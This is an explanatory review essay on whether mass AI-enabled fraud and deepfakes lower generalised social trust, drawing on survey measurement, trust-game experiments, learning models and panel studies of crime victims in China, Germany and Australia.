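# Whether mass AI-enabled deception erodes generalised social trust

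## What generalised trust is and how it is measured

Generalised trust, also called social trust, is the belief that most people, including strangers, are trustworthy. It differs from confidence in a particular friend or in the police. Social scientists study it largely because it is associated with things that societies want. *Trust in Time* (Saaranen, 2025), a doctoral thesis on how trust changes over a person's life, lists better health, higher well-being, stronger economies and less corruption. Much of that evidence is correlational, and trust may be a result of these things as well as a cause.

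Fraud is the use of deliberate deception to get money, goods or information from a victim. Other people learn of it only indirectly, through the news, a bank's warning or a relative's bad experience. AI-enabled deception is fraud, impersonation or fabricated content made or delivered with artificial intelligence, such as a phone call in a cloned voice, a deepfake (a synthetic image, video or recording of a real person) or a scam conversation that a chatbot conducts by itself. The worry is that people will stop believing in one another's honesty if such deception becomes very common. To test this, researchers have to specify which belief they mean and how to measure it.

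### Four kinds of trust

A traveller relies on generalised trust when she asks a stranger on the platform to watch her suitcase. She knows nothing about him, so her decision depends on how much she trusts people in general.

Particularised trust is trust in people one knows, such as family, friends and neighbours. An example is lending a brother money without a written agreement. Saaranen's thesis divides it into trust in known individuals and trust in members of one's own group, such as a religious or ethnic community. Freitag and Traunmüller (2009), in *Spheres of Trust*, found in German panel data that trust in close people and trust in people in general are separate dimensions, although people with more of one tend to have more of the other.

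Institutional trust is trust in organisations such as the police, courts, banks, government and news media. Someone who reports a burglary because she expects the police to take it seriously is showing institutional trust. It partly overlaps with trust in people. *Social Trust Scale (ESS)* (Breyer, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.44 between social and political trust across 29 countries, where 0 would mean that the two were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. Fraud could therefore reduce one but not the other, for instance if victims blame a bank that refused them a refund.

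Channel trust is trust in a means of contact, such as phone calls, emails, online sellers or video. People rely on it whenever they tap a link in a text message about a parcel.

Answering the larger question requires keeping these four apart. Suppose a man loses money to a caller posing as his bank and stops answering unknown numbers. He has lost trust in the telephone, and perhaps in the bank. He may still think most people are honest, reasonably enough, since people who call him unexpectedly are not a representative sample. He may now miss calls from hospitals and employers, but a fall in his generalised trust would affect much more, including how he treats new neighbours, colleagues and strangers on a railway platform. A poll in which people report growing warier of calls or videos is evidence about trust in those channels, and only a question about people in general can show whether the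 wariness has spread.

### The general trust question

Most of the evidence relies on the general trust question, which dates back to the 1950s. An interviewer asks whether the respondent thinks that "most people can be trusted" or that one "can't be too careful" with others. Respondents originally had to choose one of the two answers. Many newer surveys offer a scale from 0 (can't be too careful) to 10 (most people can be trusted), and some researchers prefer a seven-point scale. Five surveys matter most for what follows.

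| Survey | Coverage | Form of the question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Close to 100 countries, since 1981 | Two answers | New people each round |
| European Social Survey | Most of Europe, about every two years since 2002 | 0–10 | New people each round |
| US General Social Survey | United States, since 1972 | Two answers; other forms in some years | New people each round |
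| Swiss Household Panel | Switzerland, trust asked since 2002 | 0–10 | The same people, from age 14 |
| China Family Panel Studies | China, about every two years since 2010 | Two answers, plus 0–10 ratings of trust in strangers and other groups | The same people |

The last column matters for research on fraud because a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show that a person's trust fell after a fraud. A survey that draws new people each round can show that a country's trust fell, or that victims trust less than other people do.

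The answer format also affects which changes in trust a survey can detect. Someone whose trust falls from 9 to 6 on a 0–10 scale after being cheated might give the same answer as before if she had only two options. The political scientist Eric Uslaner objects that long scales encourage people to choose the middle, and the objection has some merit. When the General Social Survey tried a 0–10 scale (*trppl*) in 2024, 22% of those who gave a number chose exactly 5, while 48% went lower and 30% higher. That year, 34% called most people trustworthy on a two-answer version (*trustnv*), and 37% gave a trusting answer on a four-answer version (*cantrust*). These are raw counts from different, partly overlapping parts of the sample, so some of the difference is due to chance. Still, a researcher who compared one format in one year with another format in the next could easily mistake a difference in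 format for a change in trust.

Small changes in wording may affect the answers. The World Values Survey asks whether one needs "to be very careful", which differs slightly from the General Social Survey's wording. In 2017, 39.6% of the World Values Survey's American respondents chose the trusting answer (World Values Survey, *Most people can be trusted (Q57)*, 2024), compared with 34% in the 2018 General Social Survey (Pew Research Center, 2025). Sampling and interview method may explain part of that gap.

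### Reading an effect size

Because the scales differ, researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Breyer reports that the average answer to the general trust question in the 2012 round of the European Social Survey was 4.94, with an SD of 2.48. A drop of 0.1 SD on that question is about a quarter of a point, the same as if one person in four had moved down one step.

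In the two-answer form, the trusting answer counts as 1 and the careful answer as 0. If a share *p* of people give the trusting answer, the SD is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Where 40% say most people can be trusted, the SD is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. A fall of 0.1 SD would lower the trusting share by about 5 percentage points, from 40% to 35%, so one in eight of the people who used to trust would have changed their answer.

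Some panel studies divide a change in trust by the spread of each person's own answers over the years. Because this spread is narrower than the spread between people, the same change looks larger.

### Whom people picture, and what "careful" means

Respondents decide for themselves whom "most people" refers to. In *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked people in Britain, straight after the trust question, who had come to mind. About 42% had thought of people they knew and 22% of people they did not. Those who had thought of friends or relatives also reported more trust, and on a strict view they had answered a question about particularised trust.

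Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, repeated the exercise with 1,500 Americans and three wordings. They asked respondents about "most people", people one meets for the first time and "a total stranger", in random order, and had them describe who came to mind for each. Three coders classified a sample of the descriptions by hand, and a language model trained on their work classified the rest. The share of respondents who thought of people they knew was 31% for the first wording, 30% for the second and 13% for the third. With the "most people" wording, respondents who thought of someone they knew gave answers 0.064 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be about 0.6 points on a 0–10 scale, more than twice the quarter-point that 0.1 SD amounts to in the European data.

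This bias matters less in a panel study, because it cancels out if each person pictures the same people every time, but it does not cancel out if fraud itself changes whom they picture. A woman who used to think of her colleagues when she heard "most people", and who now thinks of a phone scammer, will give a lower answer even though her opinion of colleagues and of strangers has not changed.

The problem is worse in comparisons between countries. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?*, used data from 51 countries to estimate how wide a circle respondents have in mind, which they call the radius of trust. The radius was wider in rich countries and narrower in Confucian ones such as China, South Korea and Japan. In 2018, 64.9% of Chinese respondents gave the trusting answer, according to the World Values Survey's *Most people can be trusted (Q57)* (2023),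 far above the American share. Part of the gap probably reflects trust in familiar people, and the same caution applies to the two-answer question in the China Family Panel Studies.

Another weakness, which bears directly on fraud, is that the two standard answers are compatible. "Most people can be trusted" is a judgement about other people, while "you can't be too careful" is a policy for oneself. Someone can believe that nine people in ten are honest and still think one can't be too careful, because the tenth might empty their bank account. Fraud warnings encourage this attitude. A victim, or a reader of such warnings, might switch to the careful answer without thinking any worse of people in general, and the survey would record a loss of trust. *Trauma and Trust*, a study of refugees who had lived through war, dealt with this problem by offering "cannot be too careful" and "most people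 cannot be trusted" as separate answers, but the large surveys do not separate them.

In *Measuring Generalized Trust*, Lundmark, Gilljam and Dahlberg (2016) tested wordings of the trust question in two survey experiments, one with 12,009 volunteers and one with a probability sample of 2,947 people. They concluded that the best version asks whether it is possible to trust people, leaves out the half about being careful, and offers a seven- or eleven-point answer scale. Survey organisations have been slow to change the question because new wording breaks the comparison with earlier decades.

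Bergh, Bjørnskov and Öhrvall (2023) warn in *Nonresponse Bias in Trust Surveys* that falling response rates will distort comparisons over time if people who refuse to take part differ systematically from those who respond. Fraud could make this worse, because people who stop answering unknown numbers will also miss telephone surveys.

### The trust game

Economists who distrust survey answers watch what people do with money instead. Their standard tool is the trust game, which two strangers play once, anonymously. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes the classic version. The first player receives $10 and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to return, and may return nothing.

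Suppose she sends $5 and he receives $15. If he sends back $7, she ends with $12 and he with $8, and both have gained. If he keeps everything, she is left with $5 and he has $15. If both players were purely selfish, she would send nothing, because she would foresee that he would keep it all. Real players do send money, and researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

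The survey answer predicts this behaviour poorly, or at best unevenly. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser and colleagues, 2000) tested ten broad attitude questions and found that none was significantly related to how trustingly people acted in either of two experiments. An index of past trusting behaviour did better, correlating at 0.22 with the amount sent. *Measuring people's trust* (Ermisch, Gambetta and colleagues, 2009) also found that the standard question failed to predict choices in a money experiment with a sample of the British population, about 40% of whom were willing to trust a stranger. By contrast, the more recent *Trusting the Trust Game* (Banerjee, Galizzi and Hortala-Vallve) found a significant positive link among 1,052 people representative of the United Kingdom, and the link held after controlling for generosity and personal characteristics. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, reviewing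 work up to 2019, called the evidence mixed and the relation weak at best.

Part of the problem is the game itself, because people send money for reasons other than trust. In one experiment that the same review describes, players sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and still sent $3.63 when the other player could not return anything, so much of the money sent reflects generosity. People also dislike betrayal itself, and they demand better odds before relying on a person than before taking an equivalent gamble against chance. In *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2017), 244 Americans played 24 rounds of a yes-or-no version of the game. Their estimates of how many partners would share had only a weak effect on their choices, unless they had to state the estimate just before choosing.

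The survey question and the game can therefore give different results for the same fraud. A cheated player who sends less in the next round may think worse of strangers, or may only feel less generous or less willing to risk a second betrayal. Someone who now thinks worse of strangers may still send about as much as before.

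## Why deception might or might not lower trust in strangers

Researchers disagree about whether generalised trust is part of a person's character or a running estimate of how honest people are. Losing money to a fraud should lower the victim's trust if it is an estimate, but not if it is part of their character.

### Disposition, learning and set point

Uslaner (2002) argues in *The Roots of Trust* that generalised trust is a disposition that forms early in life, out of an optimistic view of the world that children pick up from their parents. He contrasts it with strategic trust, which rests on experience and changes with new evidence. Someone who catches her stockbroker lying should find another stockbroker, but on this view she is unlikely to change her mind about strangers. In his slides for a later presentation, *Trust Across the Globe and Time*, he says that being the victim of a crime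 does not affect generalised trust, because trusting people treat bad experiences as exceptions. He thinks economic inequality is the one present-day condition that does shape generalised trust.

The disposition account therefore predicts that a fraud will damage trust in the bank or the telephone but barely change the answer to the general trust question. Uslaner supports this account by pointing out that generalised trust is among the most stable attitudes in panel surveys. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in any given year most panel members experience nothing that would give them reason to revise their view of strangers. Their answers would be fairly stable even if all of them were willing to revise that view in response to experience.

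Migration offers a better test, because migrants swap one set of strangers for another. Saaranen reviews this research. In an early study, Gitelman followed migrants to Israel from the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans arrived with more trust, and neither group's trust changed much in the first three years. In Europe, Dinesen and Hooghe found that immigrants' trust did not improve with time in the country, but their children largely came to trust as the locals did. If fraud works the same way, a wave of it could lower a country's trust over decades, as children grow up surrounded by it, even if adults' trust did not change. Saaranen's work with Jan Mewes on Swiss unemployment also suggests that age matters. People who were unemployed in their youth were still less trusting well into adulthood, more so after longer or repeated spells, but unemployment later in life had no lasting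 effect.

The rival account is that people keep revising their trust throughout their lives according to how others treat them. Its standard statement is Glanville and Paxton's *How do We Learn to Trust?* (2007). The two sociologists later tested the idea in a laboratory in *Is Trust Rigid or Malleable?*, placing participants in a high-trust or a low-trust environment and comparing the changes in their generalised trust. Trust shifted toward the level of the environment, particularly among people whose earlier trust did not match it. This fits the learning account, since people learn more from experiences they did not expect. Whether the shift lasted beyond the experiment is a separate question.

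Saaranen prefers a compromise, the set-point account, which he borrows from research on happiness. A person's trust settles at a baseline around the start of adulthood. Later events push it up or down, but it then drifts back, as it did for most of the Swiss respondents whose trust fell in the spring of 2020. Dawson, using British panel data, also found that trust was unstable from year to year but stable over longer periods. The account predicts that a victim's trust will fall and then recover, but gives no timescale, so recovery after one year or after six would fit. It is also unclear what the account implies for someone who meets a convincing fake every week and never has a quiet period in which to recover.

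### The arithmetic of learning

The learning account also allows trust to recover, but only if honest encounters follow. Suppose people judge strangers by keeping a tally of past encounters. A man who has dealt with 20 strangers, 12 of them honest, expects the next one to be honest with a probability of 12/20, or 60%. If a fraudster then cheats him, his estimate falls to 12/21, or 57%. A younger man who has dealt with only five strangers, three of them honest, also starts at 60%, but the same fraud lowers his estimate to 3/6, or 50%.

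| Encounters so far | Belief before the fraud | After the fraud | After two more honest encounters | After the fraud, if it counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 honest, 8 dishonest | 60% | 57% | 61% | 52% |
| 3 honest, 2 dishonest | 60% | 50% | 63% | 38% |

If people learn trust from experience, someone who has had 1,200 honest and 800 dishonest encounters would hardly change his trust in strangers after another deception. Researchers could not distinguish him in a survey from a person with a fixed disposition. The learning and disposition accounts therefore differ less in their predictions about middle-aged victims than about young ones, or about people who have had few dealings with strangers.

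Two honest encounters are enough to bring both men back above 60%. In general, a person who believes that a share *p* of strangers are honest needs *p*/(1 − *p*) honest encounters to make up for one dishonest one. At 60% that is one and a half, and at 90% it is nine. Someone who is right that 90% of strangers are honest will, on average, meet nine honest ones for every cheat, so a single fraud has only a temporary effect on her trust. If dishonest encounters become twice as common and stay so, the learning account predicts that trust will settle at a lower level, while the set-point account predicts that it will drift back to where it was.

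Negativity bias, the tendency of bad information to move beliefs more than equally strong good information, makes trust fall further and recover more slowly. If a fraud counts as three bad encounters, a weight chosen only for illustration, the older man drops to 12/23, or 52%, and needs five honest encounters to get back to 60%. The bias also makes beliefs settle too low. If 75% of strangers are honest, a person who gives every cheat the same triple weight will end up believing that only half are.

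Indirect exposure counts in the same tally, but for less than personal experience. If a news story about a fraud counts as a tenth of a personal experience, twenty such stories would lower the older man's figure from 60% to about 55%. Newspapers don't report parcels that arrive as promised, so no good news offsets these stories.

### Why mistaken distrust can last

A victim's trust in strangers recovers only if she keeps dealing with them. The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning pointed out that someone who trusts a cheat usually finds out, while someone who refuses to trust an honest person never learns that the person would have treated her well.

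*Why So Cynical?* tested whether people underestimate how trustworthy others are because they usually get feedback only when they trust someone. It used a version of the trust game in which the first player either sends the money or keeps it. Participants watched 56 short videos of other people and decided each time whether to trust the person shown. One group received no feedback. Another learned how a person had behaved only after choosing to trust them, as in ordinary life. The last group learned how every person had behaved. All the groups began by underestimating how many of the people were trustworthy, and paying participants for accurate estimates did not correct this. The paper's abstract reports that the group with full feedback had become less cynical after the videos. *Trust as a personal resource*, a later chapter by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that this group's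 bias vanished, while the other two groups failed to notice that their scepticism had been unwarranted.

The same chapter reports that about 75% of players in such games prove trustworthy, and that other players underestimate the figure by some 20% to 30%. In 51 seminars with senior managers of an international bank, every group underestimated it by at least 15%. *Beliefs versus Reality* pooled 11 experiments in which 8,127 participants could lie anonymously for money. On average, they overestimated the share of others who would lie by 14 percentage points. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, reports that correcting this belief can improve social trust.

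One-sided feedback can make a fraud victim's temporary loss of trust permanent. Suppose the younger man, now at 50%, decides that this is too low and stops dealing with strangers. His tally stays at three good and three bad, so he remains at 50% however honest the people around him are. Hardin argued similarly in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992) that bad experience may lower a person's trust and so reduce their later opportunities for mutual gain. *Victimization experiences and the stabilization of victim sensitivity* (2015) proposes a psychological route to the same result. Exploitation upsets victims so much that they begin to notice signs of bad intentions much more than signs of good ones. They then avoid situations where they see signs of bad intentions, and their reaction becomes a lasting trait. The article is theoretical, and its prediction of lasting harm contradicts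 what the set-point account implies.

The feedback problem also applies to good forgeries. A victim who never discovers a deception has no new reason to distrust strangers, and may even count it as an honest encounter. Better fakes could therefore cheat more people while fewer of them learn to distrust strangers.

One-sided feedback also cannot be the full explanation, because it should make people everywhere too cynical, and they are not. *Trust miscalibration across cultures and social classes* compared how many lost wallets 9,758 people in 23 countries expected strangers to return with how many strangers did return. People were too pessimistic in rich Western countries and too optimistic in poorer, non-Western ones. Within countries, poorer people were more likely to underestimate others, which fits the idea that misplaced trust would harm them more. When the researchers told participants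 the true return rates in a randomised trial, generalised trust rose among those who had been too pessimistic and fell among those who had been too optimistic. This is evidence against Uslaner's claim that new information about "most people" is unlikely to shift trust, although an answer given soon after reading a statistic may not reflect a change of outlook. Where people overestimate strangers, learning about fraud could therefore make their beliefs more accurate.

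### Dishonest people and dishonest messages

The tally so far has treated every encounter as evidence about a different person, but AI can break that assumption. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are dishonest, and each honest person sends one message to a stranger. If each dishonest person sends five fraudulent messages, these make up 500 of the 10,400 messages, or about 5%. If an AI system writes and sends the messages for them, so that each sends 100, the fraudulent messages make up 10,000 of 19,900, or about 50%, even though only 1% of the town is still dishonest.

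The effect on generalised trust in this town depends on whether residents count messages or senders. Those who count messages will conclude that half of their fellow citizens are crooks. Those who see that a few people are behind most of the fraud will distrust messages but think no worse of their neighbours. This second response, a loss of channel trust, is accurate but difficult. A hundred identical emails about a foreign prince's inheritance look like the work of one crook, but a hundred messages with different names, styles and voices look like the work of a hundred people. AI makes such variety easy to produce, which hides how few senders there are.

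### When it pays to answer a stranger

Even residents who judge their neighbours correctly may stop answering them. Let *p* be the chance that a message is honest, *G* the gain from answering an honest one and *L* the loss from answering a fraudulent one. Ignoring a message brings neither, so answering pays on average if

*p*·*G* > (1 − *p*)·*L*.

Rearranged, this says that *p* must exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*). In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game, a player can keep $10 or risk it for the chance of $20, so *G* and *L* are both $10 and it pays to trust if more than half of the partners are trustworthy. Fraud is usually less balanced, because a reply that might bring a small benefit can expose a whole bank account. If *L* is nine times *G*, the threshold is 0.9. With a gain of £10 and a loss of £90, the town looks like this:

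| Messages per dishonest person | Fraudulent share of messages | Average result of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | gain of £5.19 |
| 11 | 10% | £0 |
| 100 | 50% | loss of £40.25 |

Once each dishonest person sends more than 11 messages, a careful reader stops answering altogether, and all 9,900 honest messages go unread. She can do this without thinking any worse of people, though she might now answer the general trust question by saying that one needs to be very careful.

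George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, describes a similar process. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars find this too low and withdraw, so the average quality drops, and the price drops with it. In the town, replies have the same role as the price. Honest people who get no answers stop writing, while dishonest people, for whom another message takes almost no effort, carry on. If half of the honest senders give up when the fraudulent share is 10%, the share rises to 18%, and readers who accepted the earlier risk now stop replying too. Fraud therefore also harms honest people whom nobody has cheated.

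People do not follow the rule closely. In two studies described in *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, players could keep $5 or pass it to a partner, who would receive $20 and could return $10. On average, players put the chance of getting money back at 45% in one study and 59% in the other, though 79% and 90% of partners returned it. They said they would need average odds of 62% and 75% to bet $5 on a lottery with the same prize. By their own figures, only 30% of players should have passed the money on, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and colleagues favour the explanation that people feel they ought to trust, because refusing would insult the other person's character.

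In two further studies, they gave students a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, in which both players choose at the same moment. Students trusted 63% of the time in the first study and 56% in the second, but cooperated only 31% and 36% of the time. Many did not notice that the two games were alike, and people who read the instructions compared the prisoner's dilemma to gambling and the trust game to doing someone a favour.

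This norm should slow the retreat that the rule predicts, at least when there seems to be a person to offend. Hanging up on a polite voice is harder than deleting a bulk text message, which insults nobody. A fraudster with a cloned voice can exploit this reluctance.

People may also benefit from trusting more than would maximise their income. Carattini and Roesti (2020), in *Trust, Happiness, and Pro-Social Behavior*, used European, Swiss and Swedish surveys and found that well-being peaks at a higher level of trust than income does. They note that trusting too little and trusting too much both cost people money, but only those who trust too much are likely to notice, because those who trust too little never see the opportunities they missed.

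### Judging strangers by the authorities

Losses also depend on what happens after a fraud. If a bank refunds half of what its customers lose, *L* in the example falls from £90 to £45, and the reader can keep answering until each dishonest person sends 22 messages instead of 11. The political scientist Bo Rothstein has done most to develop the institutional account, which makes the larger claim that institutions shape what people believe about one another.

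*The Quality of Government and Social Capital* argues that trust thrives where the officials whom citizens deal with directly are effective, impartial and fair, whereas earlier writers had credited clubs and voluntary associations with building it. Part of the reasoning is that people can't observe how honest millions of strangers are, but they can see whether the authorities catch and punish cheats. If cheating goes unpunished, more people will be tempted to cheat, so it makes sense to trust strangers less. Corruption gives people a more direct reason for distrust, since an official who takes bribes is himself a stranger who cheats.

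On this account, fraud can lower a person's trust even if she loses no money, provided she doubts that a fraudster would face any consequences. Two victims of the same scam should also end up with different levels of trust if the police investigate one case and ignore the other. The disposition account predicts no such difference, and Uslaner states that people learn generalised trust from their parents, not from political institutions. People who trust institutions also tend to trust strangers, but this does not settle the dispute, because a trusting person may take a kinder view of officials.

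The institutional account is hard to apply to AI-enabled deception. Fraudsters who use automated calls from abroad are difficult to prosecute, so citizens may see a lot of cheating and very little punishment. But they may also excuse police who are clearly trying and cannot reach the culprits. Trust in strangers could survive a low arrest rate if it depends on whether officials are fair, but probably not if it depends on whether cheating is profitable.

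## Panel studies that follow the same people before and after victimisation

Each of these accounts predicts what happens to an individual's trust after a fraud. Panel surveys can test these predictions because some respondents lose money to fraudsters between rounds.

### What a before-and-after comparison removes

Researchers who interview each person only once can only compare victims with everyone else, and the two groups may have differed before the fraud. Suppose people who will later lose money to a fraud average 4.5 on the 0–10 trust scale and everyone else averages 5.0. The fraud lowers the victims' average to 4.3. A researcher who interviews both groups afterwards finds a gap of 0.7 points, but the fraud caused only 0.2 of it. The comparison can also understate the harm, because trusting people may be easier to cheat. If future victims start at 5.3 and drop to 5.0, the researcher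 finds no gap, although the fraud lowered their average by 0.3 points.

In China, at least, some people are far more likely to fall victim to fraud than others. Xia Yiwei (夏一巍, 2025) analysed a 2018 survey of 10,270 older people in *老年群体重复诈骗被害的模式与成因*, a study of repeated fraud. The 2.84% who had fallen victim more than once suffered 50.03% of all the frauds. Xia attributes this mainly to stable traits that make some people easy targets. Emotional after-effects of an earlier fraud, such as low mood, explained only about 4% of the link between one fraud and the next. According to research on Chinese households on the World Bank's finance blog, those that cannot borrow what they need fall victim to fraud more often, apparently because they are more impatient and more eager to make new contacts.

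Researchers get round such differences by comparing each person with his or her own earlier answers. The usual model writes the trust of person *i* in year *t* as

*T*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *c*ₜ + *b*·*V*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ.

Here *a*ᵢ is the person's own usual level of trust, and *c*ₜ is whatever moved everyone's answers that year. *V*ᵢₜ is 1 if the person has recently become a victim and 0 if not, and *e*ᵢₜ is random variation. The researcher subtracts each person's average over all the years, which removes *a*ᵢ because it is the same every year. This removes the effects of upbringing, personality and a habit of choosing the middle of the scale, even though nobody measured them. The within-person effect, *b*, is the change in one person's trust after the event, beyond the change that other people showed over the same period.

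Changes in a person's life between interviews can bias the estimate. A household that loses access to credit becomes an easier target for fraud, and its members may also trust people less because they are short of money. If they are then defrauded, the model would attribute the whole fall in their trust to the fraud. Researchers can control for such events only if the survey asked about them. Reports of fraud are also unreliable. Someone who has grown bitter may describe a disappointing purchase as a scam, and victims who never discover a scam will not report it. People who become distrustful may also leave the panel, so the researchers never record their lower trust.

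Panel studies have a further limit when deception is widespread, because the term *c*ₜ absorbs any change in trust that everyone shares in a given year. If news about cloned voices lowered the trust of victims and non-victims by the same amount, the whole fall would be included in *c*ₜ and the model would show no effect of victimisation. These studies therefore measure only the trust that victims lose beyond any loss they share with everyone else.

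### The one direct test on fraud

Xia Yiwei is also the first author of *Trust No More?* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the only panel study to examine fraud by itself. Xia and colleagues used the China Family Panel Studies from 2012 to 2020 to test whether fraud lowers generalised trust and for how long. They note that earlier research had concentrated on violent crime, although fraud specifically exploits the victim's trust. They used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the chance that a person gives the trusting answer. Fraud significantly reduced generalised trust for up to two years, after which trust tended to recover.

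The abstract doesn't give the size of the drop, and the word "significantly" sets only a loose lower limit on it. If the panel contained 1,000 victims and many more non-victims, and about half of them gave the trusting answer, Xia and colleagues could have detected a gap of about 3 percentage points, or 0.06 SD. A drop five times as large would also count as significant. Logistic regression also expresses gaps as odds ratios, which tend to make them look larger. If 55% of non-victims give the trusting answer, an odds ratio of 0.8 for victims may look like a drop of a fifth, but it means that about 49% of victims give that answer, a difference of about 0.11 SD.

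The timing of the recovery is also uncertain, because the survey interviews people roughly every two years. Suppose the survey interviews two people in 2014 and 2016, and one loses money a month after the first interview and the other a month before the second. In 2016 the first person answers the trust question 23 months after the fraud, and the second answers it after one month. Whether trust takes six months or 20 to recover, the first person would be back to normal by then and the second would not, so the average for victims would still be low. By 2018 both would have recovered. The finding therefore fits a loss that fades within months as well as one that lasts nearly two years. Xia and colleagues call for more frequent data collection to establish when trust returns.

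Trust may also never fully recover. An effect that fell from 0.1 to 0.05 SD could easily stop being statistically significant even though half of it remained.

The design, as far as the abstract describes it, is weaker than the within-person comparison described above. Xia and colleagues controlled for demographic and socio-economic factors, so they compared victims with non-victims of similar age, income and so on, but such controls do not capture a stable trait like gullibility or pessimism. The recovery partly answers this objection, because a permanent difference between victims and other people could not produce a gap that closes after two years. However, a temporary difference could produce one if, for example, members of a household trusted less during two hard years and also fell for a fraud because they were desperate for money. Their trust would then return when the hard years ended,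 whether or not the fraud had affected it.

Chinese respondents tend to think of a narrower circle of people when they answer the trust question, so a victim's lower answer may also partly reflect suspicion of acquaintances. That suspicion would be reasonable for someone who had lost money through a friend's investment scheme, but it would make the answer weaker evidence about trust in strangers.

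### Violence, theft and scams in Germany

Panel studies of crime in general isolate change within a person better, but they mix fraud with other offences. *Victimization and Its Consequences for Well-Being* (Janssen, Oberwittler and Koeber, 2020) used a postal survey of 140 neighbourhoods in Cologne and Essen, with one questionnaire sent in spring 2014 and another 18 months later. Of the 6,565 people aged 25 to 89 who returned the first, Janssen and colleagues analysed the 2,928 who also returned the second and answered every relevant question. They excluded cases where the two questionnaires gave a different sex or year of birth, since someone else in the household had probably filled in one of them.

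Janssen and colleagues sorted the nine kinds of crime in the questionnaires into two categories. Violent crime covered assault, sexual assault, and harassment or threats, and 16% of people reported at least one such incident between the two questionnaires. Property crime covered burglary and attempted burglary, theft, damage, cheating in a purchase, and scams, and 37% reported at least one. The property category therefore combines fraud victims with victims of crimes such as theft.

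One violent incident lowered generalised trust by 0.13 SD, and repeated violence lowered it by 0.29 SD. Repeated violence in the victim's own neighbourhood lowered it by 0.46 SD, almost a full point on the 0–10 scale. Property crime produced no detectable fall in trust, even among repeat victims. Repeat victims of property crime did have lower trust than other people, which is consistent with a difference that existed before the crimes. In a survey that interviewed everyone only once, that difference would have looked like an effect of the crimes.

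Janssen and colleagues conclude that within-person effects were considerably smaller than differences between people, which is true of most of their outcomes, including worry about crime and satisfaction with life. For trust after repeated violence, however, the two figures are almost identical, at 0.285 and 0.291 SD. Comparisons between victims and other people exaggerate the harm of some crimes more than others, so no single correction would work for all of them.

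The null result for property crime is compatible with a large effect of fraud on its victims. If a fifth of the property-crime victims had been scammed, each of them had lost 0.2 SD of trust, and the other offences had no effect, the average fall for the whole category would be 0.04 SD. The smallest effect of repeated property crime that Janssen and colleagues could distinguish from chance, on any outcome, was 0.07 SD. They also think that they underestimate effects in general, because the people who dropped out after the first questionnaire were poorer, more worried about crime and slightly less trusting than those who stayed.

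An earlier study, *Negative Experiences and Trust* (Bauer, 2015), analysed the causal effect of victimisation on generalised trust. According to Janssen and colleagues' review of the literature, it found no substantial effect. This agrees with the later findings on property crime but gives less support for an effect of violence.

Average effects may be small because most crimes are minor. If so, serious or repeated crimes should do more damage. *When does criminal victimization undermine generalized trust?* (2024) tested this with two panels from two German cities, one of 3,401 people in 2014 and 2015 and one of 2,932 people in 2020 and 2021. The analysis adjusted for each person's trust at the first interview and weighted the non-victims to match the victims as a group as closely as possible. The abstract reports only weak evidence that severe or multiple crimes lower trust more. Violent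 crimes and some forms of multiple victimisation had stronger effects in the earlier panel but not the later one.

The earlier panel appears to be the same one that Janssen and colleagues used, since the years, the setting and the initial figure of 3,401 people all match. It therefore adds little independent support for their findings on violence. The later panel is independent, but its results do not confirm those findings. The pandemic may have contributed to the difference, because lockdowns changed how people lived and which crimes they experienced, but the first result may also have been partly chance. The study's warning that findings on the most severe experiences are the least reliable applies to both panels. Few people suffer several serious crimes within 18 months, and few non-victims resemble them closely enough to serve as a comparison.

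### Whether lost money is enough

Fraud victims lose money and also learn that someone set out to cheat them. If losing money lowers trust by itself, part of fraud's effect on trust has little to do with deception, and a refund might undo that part.

*Financial Shocks and the Erosion of Interpersonal Trust* (Jetter and Kristoffersen, 2017) uses data from a national Australian panel survey that covered 22,112 people in up to six rounds between 2005 and 2014. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "Generally speaking, most people can be trusted" on a scale from 1 to 7. This wording leaves out the ambiguous half of the standard trust question, about being careful. Respondents also reported whether various events had happened to them in the past 12 months, including a major worsening of their finances (the survey's example was bankruptcy).

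The table shows Jetter and Kristoffersen's estimates converted to standard deviations (SD). The middle column compares people who had experienced an event with people who had not, and the right-hand column shows the change within the same person. The middle-column figures adjust for income and other characteristics, except those for financial loss and gain.

| Event in the past year | Difference between people | Change in the same person |
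|---|---|---|
| Major financial loss | −0.44 | −0.13 |
| Violence | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| Property crime | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Separation from a partner | −0.28 | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Dismissal or redundancy | −0.16 | 0.00 (could be chance) |
| Major financial gain | +0.06 | +0.01 (could be chance) |

Comparing different people overstates the effect of violence on trust by a factor of about four and that of property crime by more than two. Separation and dismissal also appear to lower trust in that comparison, but the effect nearly disappears when researchers follow the same people over time. A major financial loss still lowers trust in the same people, by at least as much as a crime does.

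After a major financial loss, people also agreed less that most of those they meet keep their word or make agreements honestly. Jetter and Kristoffersen suggest that people credit gains to themselves and blame losses on others. In support, they found that people who had suffered a financial loss felt less in control of their lives, by about a quarter of an SD. Their evidence linking a sense of control to trust is weaker, because they could only compare different people in a single year. Even so, fraud victims have more reason than most people to blame someone else for their loss.

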